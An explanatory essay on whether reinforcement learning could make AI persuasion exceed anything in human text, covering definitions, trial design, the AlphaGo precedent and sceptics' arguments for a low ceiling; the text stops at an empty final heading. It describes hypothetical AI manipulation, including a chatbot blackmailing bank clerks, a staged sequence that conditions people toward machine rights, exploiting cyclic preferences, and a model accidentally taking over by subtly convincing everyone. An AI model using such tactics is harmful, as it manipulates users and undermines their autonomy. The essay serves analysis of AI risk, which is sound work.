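# Whether optimization could make AI more persuasive than anything in human text

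## What "superhuman" and "beyond human text" mean for persuasion

Superhuman persuasion is the supposed ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to change people's minds more effectively than people can. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by imitating a huge amount of human text, so they start out with the persuasive methods that humans have written down. Developers can then train them further on results, such as whether listeners change their minds. Some people expect this further training to produce methods that no human has used, and others doubt it.

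On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The post, which has 3.7 million views in the copy shown in University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, gave no mechanism or definition. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, noted that Altman had not explained the strange outcomes, and asked several commentators about the post, each of whom had a different ability in mind. Christopher Alexander, an analytics executive, thought that AI would become very good at finding out which content works and when, but would not discover some subliminal code. Aiden Buzzetti, who runs a political organisation, pictured something like a gifted human speaker. Phil Siegel,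 the founder of a disaster-preparedness centre, said that some AI had already reached superhuman persuasion.

Altman returned to the subject on 17 October 2025 in a live interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He said that people who think about AI safety mostly worry about villains who use AI or about AI that seizes power on purpose, but he found it "much scarier" that the models might "accidentally take over the world". In his scenario, everybody talks to one model, which keeps learning from the world and subtly convinces people of something without intending to. His only explanation of how this would work was "It learned that somehow." Cowen answered that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

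### What counts as persuasion

In everyday use, persuasion implies intent. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) leaves intent out so that its definition covers accidental persuasion, and defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking the company's conversational model LaMDA for discriminatory language in 2022 and became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not intended. The broader definition also suits a discussion of training, because a training process can favour whatever persuades people even if nobody planned it.

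Some writers use "persuasion" for every form of influence, including force, while others reserve it for rational argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into coercion, exploitation (taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion, which the listener can at least in theory resist. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which relies on mental shortcuts, biases or misrepresentation. Deception is the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief.

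Philosophers also dispute what counts as manipulation. One influential criterion is whether the influence bypasses the listener's reason, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives counterexamples in both directions. Peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without bypassing their reason, while ordinary trust in what others tell us involves little conscious reasoning and is hardly manipulation. The distinction matters less here than in ethics, because the question is how strongly a machine can move people and by what means. Honest argument and manipulation both change minds through communication, so both count as persuasion here.

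Threats, bribes and trades need to be considered separately from persuasion by words alone. In an invented example, a chatbot asks a hundred bank clerks to waive a security check. It succeeds with three using words alone, forty when it is given their private messages and threatens to publish them, and thirty when it can instead offer each clerk $20,000. If blackmail counts as persuasion, this chatbot is a formidable persuader; if not, a competent con artist may well do better. The chatbot's greater success comes from the messages and the money. A human blackmailer with the same messages would presumably sway about forty clerks too, and blackmail is not a new tactic.

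Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communication, and not by force, payment or threat. Information can usually be told from a threat by who controls the consequence. "The brakes will fail" is information, while "If you don't approve this, I will cut the brakes" is coercion. The codebook in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which covers persuasion between AI agents, also excludes such threats. It does count a favour done unasked before making a request as persuasion, and calls this reciprocity. A favour offered on condition that the other side complies is a trade. Not everyone excludes payment, however. Carl Hovland and his colleagues, the psychologists whom Burtell and Woodside follow on effective persuasion, listed a speaker's ability to offer incentives such as money among the things that make persuasion succeed.

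### Three claims under one name

In its weakest sense, "superhuman" means better than average people, or better than the people in a particular study. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) sorts studies into those where models matched human persuaders, those where they did worse, and those that suggest "superhuman performance", which requires only that the model beat the humans in that study. OpenAI (2024) set a stricter threshold in the system card, or safety report, that it published for its o1 models in December 2024. For its persuasion tests, it reserved "clear superhuman performance" for results above the 95th percentile of humans and placed its models at roughly the 80th to 90th. It based these percentiles on the chance that raters would find a model's argument more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. A model at the 95th percentile would still be less persuasive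 than one person in twenty, and the ratings don't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

A stronger claim is that AI persuades better than the most persuasive people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this against champion debaters and professional canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Clark (2026) reported their finding in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter issue with "Superpersuasion" in its title. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) applies a similar label to a program for student policy debate, but its evidence concerns the quality of the arguments and strategy.

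The strongest claim is that AI persuasion would differ in kind from anything people do, and it has two readings that are easy to confuse. One is about the size of the effect. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, had a "Critical" level for persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by thezvi, quotes the framework's description of this level as a model strong enough to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their natural interest. No human can do that. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

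The other reading is about the methods a model uses, which the Critical level doesn't specify. A model might reach that level by using familiar methods tirelessly and with perfect recall. Another might find a trick that nobody has ever used and gain only two points on an attitude scale with it. Evidence that a model is highly persuasive is therefore not evidence that its methods are new, and the reverse is also true.

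An informal 2026 scale from online debate about AI risk ranks persuasive ability in five levels. At level 1, below human ability, the AI can explain a well-supported idea convincingly but cannot match a friend or a decent salesman. Level 2 is ordinary human ability, such as that of someone close to you who badly wants something, or the best salesman at a local car dealer. Level 3 is the ability of a charismatic leader, who can give followers goals they would never otherwise have had. Level 4, "hypnotic", goes well beyond the most persuasive humans. At 4a, the AI does what a charismatic leader does, but adapts it to each of a great many people at once. At 4b, it gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that look incomprehensible. Level 5 is complete control, in which the right sounds could make a person do anything the body is capable of. The scale's author would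 be surprised to see anything above 4a.

The scale is useful mainly because it marks where persuasion goes beyond human means, which is at level 4b. The levels up to 4a differ only in how good the persuasion is and how widespread. But the scale is too coarse to separate the results of existing experiments. A champion debater who moves strangers by eight points in 15 minutes and an AI that moves them by thirteen both belong somewhere between levels 2 and 3.

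### How a model learns to persuade

Imagine a developer who wants a chatbot that can persuade residents that their city should close its centre to cars.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has the model predict each next word in a vast quantity of text. After every prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word the human writer chose becomes slightly more probable. The text includes letters to newspapers, campaign leaflets and transcripts of council meetings. If the developer then asks for a case against cars, the model produces the sort of thing a person would have written, such as an appeal to clean air and quiet streets or a story about a child on a bicycle. Pretraining doesn't favour good arguments over common ones, so the model learns to imitate bad leaflets as well as good ones.

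Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the chatbot by trial and error instead of imitation. The chatbot talks to residents, each conversation gets a score, and the algorithm makes the model's choices in high-scoring conversations more likely. Pretraining raises the probability of human text, while RL raises the expected score, an objective that doesn't include human text. If an odd remark that no campaigner has ever made scores higher than an argument about clean air, the odd remark becomes more likely, much as AlphaGo came to play moves that Go experts had not considered.

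The score is the reward signal, and the developer has to choose it. Suppose it is the change in a resident's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. A resident who moves from 40 to 55 yields a reward of 15, and one who drops from 40 to 38 yields −2. If the reward were instead the resident's rating of how convincing the chatbot was, training would raise that rating, and a chatbot can probably raise it by being agreeable. A reward can also mix several aims. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) covers, among others, a system whose reward combined persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and the avoidance of repetition.

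People are slow to supply such scores. Conversations in the first trial by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a million of that length would take about 27 years back to back. So the developer might collect twenty thousand real conversations and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a conversation will move a resident. The reward model can then score as many new conversations as the developer generates. It can also be used without further training of the chatbot. In this method, called best-of-n selection, the chatbot drafts several replies, say ten, and sends the one the reward model scores highest. In either case, the chatbot gets better at whatever the reward model scores highly, so its gains with real residents depend on how accurately the reward model predicts their responses.

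### How researchers measure a change of mind

Most recent trials use a design close to that of Hackenburg and colleagues' first study. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale, talked by text with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic.

In an invented example, 300 residents start with an average score of 50 on the car-free centre and are randomly assigned to three groups of 100. After the conversations, the group that talked to the AI averages 62, the group that talked to a human campaigner 57, and the control group 52. The control group rose two points although nobody tried to persuade it, perhaps because the questions set people thinking. The AI's effect is therefore 62 − 52 = 10 points and the campaigner's is 57 − 52 = 5, so the AI is ahead by 5. Random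 assignment makes it unlikely that this difference arose only because one persuader got residents who were easier to persuade.

An average shift of ten percentage points could mean that every resident moved by ten, or that one in five moved by fifty and the rest didn't move at all. It is not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Estimates from small groups are also imprecise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, which is typical on such a scale, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups of 100 is about 7 points, more than the AI's whole lead. With 1,000 people in each group, it falls to a little over 2. This is why these trials are so large. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, collected 18,978 conversations.

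The measured effect also depends on the control group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave its control group information cards that favoured one side. If such cards moved people by 6 points and a chatbot moved them by 10, the chatbot's recorded effect would be 4, whereas a neutral control would have given 10. The result also depends on when the effect is measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

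Some research uses a cruder measure. On Reddit's forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to a comment that changes it. *Change My View?* (2026) draws on 3,051 such posts and separates full reversals from partial revisions and from concessions that the other side has a point. The disputes are real, but the posters asked for counterarguments, there is no control group, and a delta alone does not show which of these three outcomes occurred.

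### What would count as a new tactic

"Beyond human text" is a lower bar than "beyond humans". Much of what a good nurse or a good swindler knows about persuading people has never been written down, so a model that rediscovered it would go beyond its training text without doing anything unprecedented. Strictly, a tactic is new only if it is absent from the entire human record, so an old tactic used faster, longer or in a better combination doesn't count. Nobody can search the whole record, but tests can make a claim that a tactic is new more or less credible.

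Suppose that after long training on results, the car-free chatbot starts asking residents the colour of their front door just before it makes its main argument, and its effect rises by four points.

One test is how often a model that only imitates people would make the same persuasive move. The test should compare moves rather than exact wording, because any particular 200-word message is extremely improbable. The developer can ask the pretrained model for the most persuasive conversation it can produce, and repeat this 10,000 times. If the door question never appears, its true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That is good evidence that imitation alone rarely produces the question, at least under that prompt.

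Another is whether the move fits a known type. The codebook in *Inter-Agent Influence* lists authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity and social proof, among others. Hackenburg and colleagues tracked seven mechanisms in their fundraising study:

- emotional activation
- concrete plans to act
- appeals to the kind of person one is
- small commitments that grow
- anticipated regret
- information about the issue
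- information about what a donation achieves

Such catalogues are so broad that any tactic can be made to fit an existing category. The door question could go under liking, because it is small talk, or under commitment, because it gets a harmless first answer. A fairer check is to replace it with questions about the weather or the resident's dog. If those work just as well, the chatbot has found small talk, but if only the door question works, the label doesn't explain why.

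The last test is whether the effect survives after accounting for known causes. For AI, the obvious candidates are length and claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of this test on the AI's lead over people. They predicted each participant's final attitude from the starting attitude, the logarithm of the number of claims, and whether the persuader was human. After this adjustment, human persuaders moved attitudes an estimated 0.9 points less than the AI (95% interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 more), which leaves little for an unknown tactic to explain. But their AI was prompted to supply information, so an exotic tactic was unlikely to appear. Statistical adjustment can also hide a tactic's effect. If the door question made residents more receptive to each claim, or lengthened the conversation so that more claims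 fitted in, part of its effect would be attributed to the claims. A safer test is an experiment that randomly assigns residents to the same chatbot with or without the question, keeping the length and the number of claims equal.

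## The case that optimization will discover new tactics

People who expect optimization to discover new persuasive tactics can point to AlphaGo, the clearest precedent for a machine that learned from people and then found things they had missed. AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, learned to play the board game Go first from human games and then from wins and losses. A chatbot trained first on human text and then on whether it changes people's minds would go through the same two stages.

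### How AlphaGo went beyond human games

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a neural network, the policy network, to imitate human players. It learned to predict the player's next move from 30 million positions in games on an online Go server. On positions outside its training data, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. Like pretraining on text, this stage favours common choices over good ones.

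The next stage was reinforcement learning. The researchers copied the policy network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win scored +1 and a loss −1, and nothing that happened during the game counted. The formulas for the two stages are nearly identical. Let p(a|s) be the probability that the network gives to move a in position s. Imitation adjusts the network in the direction that increases

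log p(a|s), where a is the human's move.

Reinforcement learning adjusts it in the direction that increases

z × log p(a|s), where a is the network's own move and z is the result of the game, +1 or −1.

So every move in a won game becomes more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. The second formula does not use human play. The method is crude, because a bad move in a won game also becomes more likely, and it takes many games for such errors to cancel out. But the retrained network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. The best earlier network that had learned only from human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

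The researchers also trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When they trained it on human games, it memorized the outcomes, so its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the program play 30 million games against itself and trained the network on one position from each. The two errors were now almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. There had been too few human games for this purpose, and self-play could supply as many more as the researchers wanted.

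During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with a search through possible continuations. Each simulated line of play follows, at every step, the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average result of that move in the search so far. The other is a bonus proportional to

P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that have tried this move. Moves that people often play therefore get early attention. But the bonus of an untried move keeps growing with N, so a long enough search eventually tries moves that people hardly ever play. If one of them turns out well, its average result keeps the search coming back to it. At the end AlphaGo plays the move that the search has visited most.

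This explains how AlphaGo could play a move to which its own model of human play gave a very low probability. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Professional commentators at first took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake (Google DeepMind, 2026), but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. In a comment on Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten the previous October, said that this figure came from the program's own calculations and that the move went against all conventional teaching.

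People can also find moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Google gave the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him that game. Moves this unlikely are also fairly common when added together. A Go position typically has about 250 legal moves, and if each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, they would still account for 2.5% of play. Nearly all such moves are blunders. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both improbable and good, and AlphaGo could tell it was good only because it could estimate who would win. Similarly, the chatbot that asks residents about their front doors can easily generate odd remarks, but finding out which ones work is hard.

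### AlphaGo Zero

The program that beat Lee still relied heavily on human play. Silver and colleagues found that a network trained to imitate human moves was better at proposing moves for the search than a stronger network trained on the results of games. They suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. It was therefore possible that AlphaGo needed human games to discover anything interesting.

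The next version, AlphaGo Zero, settled this. It was given the rules of Go and started from random moves, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network suggested moves and estimated the winner. The program played whole games against itself, using a search that started from the network's suggestions and usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves the search favoured and the actual winner of the game. The next search started from a better network, so it found better moves again.

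After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which converts differences in rating into chances of winning. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has exceeded 3,900. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one in 1,600 games against the larger version.

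Another comparison from the same experiments matters more for persuasion. The researchers trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting what professionals would play, and at first it was also the stronger player. AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours, which showed that predicting experts well and playing well are different skills.

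Much of what AlphaGo Zero discovered was already known, including standard openings, endgame technique and the corner sequences that professionals use. After 47 hours it was most often playing a corner invasion that is common in professional games, and it switched only later to a variation that nobody had known. It also learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, relatively late. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* calls such new knowledge "machine-unique knowledge" and gives move 37 as its main example. If persuasion went the same way, a system would probably rediscover flattery and peer pressure long before it found anything new.

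### What human players had been missing

Salespeople, preachers and politicians may have missed good tactics, even though they have had centuries to find them and a great deal at stake. Go players had also had centuries, and professionals played for titles and prize money, yet AI found strong moves that they had missed.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each move with the best alternative, and measured novelty by how early each game departed from every earlier sequence in their data. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Games also began to depart from known sequences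 earlier.

Their statistical model also suggests why tradition had lasted so long. Before the programs appeared, novel moves scored on average 0.61 points lower on their quality index than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09. Professionals who experimented in 1990 could therefore expect to do worse, so they had good reason to stick with tradition even though better moves existed.

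The players seem to have done more than memorize the programs' moves. Their play also improved on moves that differed from the program's choice, and between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Since these are trends over time, something else could have caused them, and Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have" improved human decisions. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes it more likely that AI caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

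So a mature profession can overlook good methods that its members are able to use once they see them. Persuaders may have overlooked even more, because they get less feedback than Go players, who learn who won at the end of every game. A campaigner often leaves a doorstep without knowing whether the conversation changed anything. The Go players' recovery also suggests that a new tactic might not stay unique to machines for long, since people would copy it.

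### The argument applied to persuasion

The case for persuasion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human text records what people have tried, which need not be what would have worked best.
2. A system that trains on results can try conversations that nobody has ever had.
3. People's choices contain regular inconsistencies that a persuader can exploit.
4. So, with enough search, such a system should find effective tactics that are missing from the human record.

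The first premise is hard to dispute. A campaign leaflet in the training text doesn't come with a count of the people it persuaded, and its writer couldn't easily have found out. Suppose a tactic adds two points on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a campaigner would need about 2,450 conversations with the tactic and as many without it. At ten conversations a day, testing that one tactic would take about two working years. A company whose chatbot had 100,000 such conversations a day would have enough data in little over an hour, provided it could measure attitudes before and after each one. Human persuaders have probably found the big, obvious effects, but they had almost no chance of finding many of the small ones, or of noticing which tactics work only on certain people.

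In 2020, a writer in the online debate about AI risk made an argument that builds on this advantage. The writer compared some strategies of persuasion to a complicated engine, which works well only after somebody has refined every part. People never have the data or time to do that, but a system with access to millions of conversations with similar targets does. In the writer's invented example, a chatbot gets people of a certain type to consider and reject the idea that we live in a computer simulation, then challenges them to justify their prejudice against conscious machines. When they become flustered, as 90% do, the chatbot responds sympathetically and changes the subject. A week later, it argues for machine rights, and half of them go along with it, compared with 10% of people who have not had this preparation. The writer added that past propagandists had to rely on slow, noisy feedback,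 while a system like this could learn constantly from the whole population. Even so, the writer expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and doubted that they would improve massively.

Another version of the argument replaces the millions of conversations with a model of the listener. If a system can simulate a person accurately, it can test many arguments on the simulation and keep whichever works best, which makes persuasion an ordinary optimization problem. It could also learn which arguments suit which kinds of people. A sceptic in the same discussion objected that persuasion involves much more than words. The same sentence has a different effect coming from a big, frightening man than from a child or something the listener knows is a machine, and cult leaders have also used drugs and power games. But the sceptic admitted having no real argument against simulating people and then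 doing more of whatever worked.

The number of untried conversations is enormous. If a chatbot can choose among ten kinds of remark at each of eight turns, there are 100 million possible sequences, even before it adapts any of them to the listener. But this doesn't guarantee that any of the untried conversations are good. There are also far more ways to arrange ten thousand bricks than anyone has tried, and most of them are useless. The argument is incomplete without some reason to expect that good conversations remain undiscovered.

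Every move in Go consists of placing a stone on the board, so a new strategy can only be a new arrangement of familiar actions. The sequence about simulations and machine rights also combines old tactics, since interrogators have long known how to rattle people and then comfort them. The comparison with Go therefore supports only the conclusion that search would very likely find better combinations of known tactics. To find a new tactic, search would have to discover some feature of human psychology that nobody has used before.

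### The argument from incoherent preferences

The third premise gives a reason to expect such features. In economics and decision theory, coherent preferences can't go round in a circle. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea is open to a "money pump". A trader can charge a penny for each swap to the preferred drink, and after three swaps the person has the original drink and three pennies less. Some participants in the online debate argue that the less coherent people's preferences are, the more room there is for a persuader who can see the inconsistencies.

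Suppose a resident of our city prefers a car-free centre to a one-way system, a one-way system to the present traffic, and the present traffic to a car-free centre. If the resident compares the options two at a time and drops the loser each time, the order of comparison decides the result:

| First comparison | Winner | Compared next with | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present traffic or one-way system | One-way system | Car-free centre | Car-free centre |
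| One-way system or car-free centre | Car-free centre | Present traffic | Present traffic |
| Car-free centre or present traffic | Present traffic | One-way system | One-way system |

A chatbot that controls the order can therefore get any of the three results without lying or giving the resident new information.

This only works if the inconsistency is regular, because the chatbot could learn nothing from random answers. A resident who firmly prefers the present traffic to everything else has no circle to exploit. Somebody who notices the circle may resolve it, and the next campaigner can undo the result by putting the options in a different order. Setting the agenda in this way is also an old political trick. For the premise to lead to new tactics, people must have many other inconsistencies that nobody has catalogued, perhaps because they are small or differ from person to person. The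 participant who made this argument thought people do have them, and pointed to the large amount of data online about almost everyone. They suspected that someone who knew you well enough could persuade you of more than you could persuade yourself of. They expected this to work on individuals, and agreed with sceptics that a single message for everybody has much less potential.

### What made Go tractable

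Google concluded from AlphaGo's match with Lee that the same technology might find overlooked solutions in other areas, since AlphaGo had found moves that people "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". How far that applies to persuasion depends on which features of Go made the search possible.

Go has fixed rules, and AlphaGo Zero's developers gave the system all of them, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves, including ones nobody had ever played. This supports premise 2, that a system can explore beyond the human record. The fixed rules also support the conclusion, because a strong corner sequence is still strong a year after its discovery. People, however, may grow wary of a persuasive trick once enough of them have heard about it.

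Every game of Go ends in an undisputed win or loss. This exact score lets a program separate good moves from popular ones, which makes the gap described in premise 1 useful. But when a resident moves a slider from 40 to 55, the answer may reflect politeness, or a change of mind that will be gone by next week.

The phrase "with enough search" in the conclusion relies on trials being free and unlimited. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. The same number of conversations with people, at the typical length in Hackenburg and colleagues' first trial, would add up to about 130 years.

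Finally, AlphaGo had a perfect simulator. Its search could play out any continuation exactly, and its opponent in training was a copy of itself. This also supports premise 2, and anyone who wants to practise on simulated listeners would need the same thing. A copy is a good training partner in Go because one player's win is the other's loss, so a line of play that wins against the best possible reply also wins against every weaker one. AlphaGo Zero could therefore learn to beat people without knowing anything about them. Persuasion offers no such guarantee, because a listener is not simply an opponent looking for the most damaging reply, and what moves one person may annoy another. A chatbot that practises on copies of itself will learn what persuades chatbots, which may not persuade people.

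The 2020 argument includes a similar concession. It describes a hypothetical sequence of inputs that could make a target adopt a whole ideology or change sides in a conflict. According to the argument, this would presumably fail on humans but might work on AI systems, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it until something succeeds.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to games like Go, where the players have exactly opposed interests and can both see the whole position. They also say that very similar algorithms have been highly effective in other areas, including robotics and online recommendation. Recommendation is the closest of these to persuasion because its success depends on what people choose. It shows that reinforcement learning can work when the outcome depends on human behavior, although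 getting someone to pick a video is much easier than changing their mind.

None of these features of Go supports premise 3. Go contained undiscovered good moves because it is too large for anyone to work through, with about 250 legal moves at each of roughly 150 turns. That would have been true even if Lee Sedol's preferences had been perfectly consistent. AlphaGo therefore provides no evidence about whether people have large, regular inconsistencies that are still unknown.

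## The case that human persuadability sets a low ceiling

Sceptics answer that there is a persuadability ceiling, a limit on how much any message or conversation could change a given person's mind in a given setting, whoever or whatever is talking to them. If the ceiling is low, it hardly matters how many untried conversations a machine can search through, because none of them would change anyone's mind much.

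Suppose an ordinary campaigner moves our residents 3 points towards a car-free centre, and the best campaigner in the country moves them 8. The ceiling is the most that any conversation could move them. If it is 9 points, a chatbot can beat the best human by only one point, whatever tactic it uses. But the ordinary campaigner's result is also compatible with a ceiling of 40, which would leave room for much more powerful tactics. To rule these out, a sceptic has to show that no possible conversation, including those nobody has tried, could do much better than the best human. Even then, a new tactic might work faster, moving residents 9 points in one minute when the best campaigner needs twenty minutes to move them 8. Sceptics have four separate arguments for a low ceiling. None of them rules out powerful new tactics, but they do make some kinds of superhuman persuasion look unlikely.

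### Skill ceilings

One sceptic in the online debate about AI risk points out that some activities reward skill much more than others. Two competent players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so even the most intelligent being imaginable could not beat a ten-year-old who knows the right moves. Medicine and law reward years of training, and in chess and mathematics a tiny group dominates everyone else. The sceptic thinks that such high ceilings are rare and occur mostly in formal systems with clear rules, an objective score and little noise. Persuasion has none of these features, and the people being persuaded adapt and resist.

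Sceptics argue that great persuaders are hard to find. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, usually in circumstances that suited them, and nobody has done so in several different political environments. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work. Once salespeople reach a fairly low level of skill, their success depends mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Many recognized experts do badly at political forecasting, which is closely related to political skill and easier to score. Even the "superforecasters", the unusually accurate amateurs studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, outperform other people only over limited periods.

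Others in the discussion objected that Lyndon Johnson clearly had extraordinary political talent. A bigger problem with the argument is that noise can hide skill without limiting it. Suppose one persuader is on average 3 points better than another, while luck varies the result of each conversation with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each has one conversation, the better persuader will get the better result only 66% of the time, but if each has 100, the better persuader's average will be higher practically every time. Luck also decides most poker hands, yet good players still win over a season. A politician fights perhaps ten elections in a lifetime, all under different conditions, so a genius at persuasion could easily go unrecognized.

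Adaptation is a more serious obstacle than noise, but people's growing wariness only shortens the time a new tactic works, without preventing anyone from finding one.

The best reply accepts the argument for mass messages but rejects it for individuals. A speech uses the same words for everyone, so its writer can work only with the few things a large audience has in common, and politicians have used polls to study those for decades. In a conversation, a speaker can adapt to one person's beliefs. One participant imagined a politician who spends 15 minutes alone with a voter and keeps volunteering opinions the voter already holds. Afterwards, the voter hears agreement even in the politician's vaguest public speeches. A chatbot can do this with a million voters, which no human candidate has time to do.

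So far, experiments on tailoring have given this reply little support. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4, a leading model at the time, information about each participant and had it write that person a political message on the spot. The messages were persuasive, but their effect was not statistically different from that of generic messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested customized messages and interactive ones that encouraged people to think the issue through. Neither was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

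Hackenburg and Margetts tailored their messages to demographic attributes. A system that had read ten years of someone's email would have far more information about that person, but how much this would help is uncertain. The writer who proposed the five-level scale of persuasive ability doubts that tailoring messages to more than about a hundred types of people would make much difference.

Even if tailoring adds little, we can't infer from the small differences between human persuaders how far they all are from the ceiling. The fastest sprinters are only about 15% faster than good club runners, but a motorcycle is much faster than either.

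### What words can carry

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "I don't care how good your words are," he said. "Words don't work that way."

The writer who proposed the five-level scale agrees with him, arguing that a system, however intelligent, can use only the information it receives and the actions open to it. A superhuman chess engine with only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre human. Similarly, a machine could surely convince you in five minutes that 2 + 2 = 4, but would struggle to persuade you in 500 words to kill your grandmother. You could also end the conversation by closing the laptop. Prisoners are often as clever as their guards and see them every day, but they don't generally talk their way out of prison.

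The same author compares a persuader to someone attacking a computer from the outside. Two computers can display the same picture and accept the same input while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. A persuader similarly sees only a person's outward behavior, so they can try crude approaches, such as offering money, but can't find the exact string of words that would exploit how that particular person's brain works.

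Participants in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum put the limit somewhat higher. A user named trevor1 proposed that some combination of 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30% of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence could find it. Another user replied that the most influential tweets are probably already close to the limit for a standard message, since millions of people compete to write them. trevor1 admitted that this competition largely defeated the idea. But the same critic thought "the sky's the limit" for a message written for one individual, which might change the course of that person's life. Others doubted that too, arguing that 200 words leave little room for complicated ideas and the evidence for them, and that even a superintelligence would have limited time to search and an imperfect model of its target.

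A message can have a large effect while containing little information. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about 10⁴³ sequences of ten words, so choosing one conveys only 143 bits, about as much as 18 typed characters take up on a computer. Yet the six words "Your daughter is in intensive care" will make a parent leave a meeting, because the parent already loves the daughter and believes the caller. A few words can set off a strong motive that is already there, but they can hardly create one. Caplan's example is convincing because he has no such motive for the ten words to set off, and he would still be right if the message were a hundred words long.

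The obvious reply is that an AI system can use more than ten words, and more than text. Someone who talks to a voice assistant for 15 minutes a day spends 91 hours a year with it, and at 150 words a minute they exchange about 820,000 words. The assistant can also use tone of voice, pictures and video, and each answer the person gives reveals something about what they care about. A person who relies on it for work and advice is also less likely to end the conversation. Altman's worry was closer to this than to Caplan's ten words, because he imagined everybody talking to the same model for a long time.

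But more contact doesn't guarantee influence. Some married couples talk for forty years, with the advantages of voice, touch and shared history, and still vote for different parties. The limits of the channel are a good reason to expect a low ceiling for short messages to strangers, but a much weaker reason to expect one for long relationships. They also don't rule out new tactics with small effects.

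### Evolved resistance

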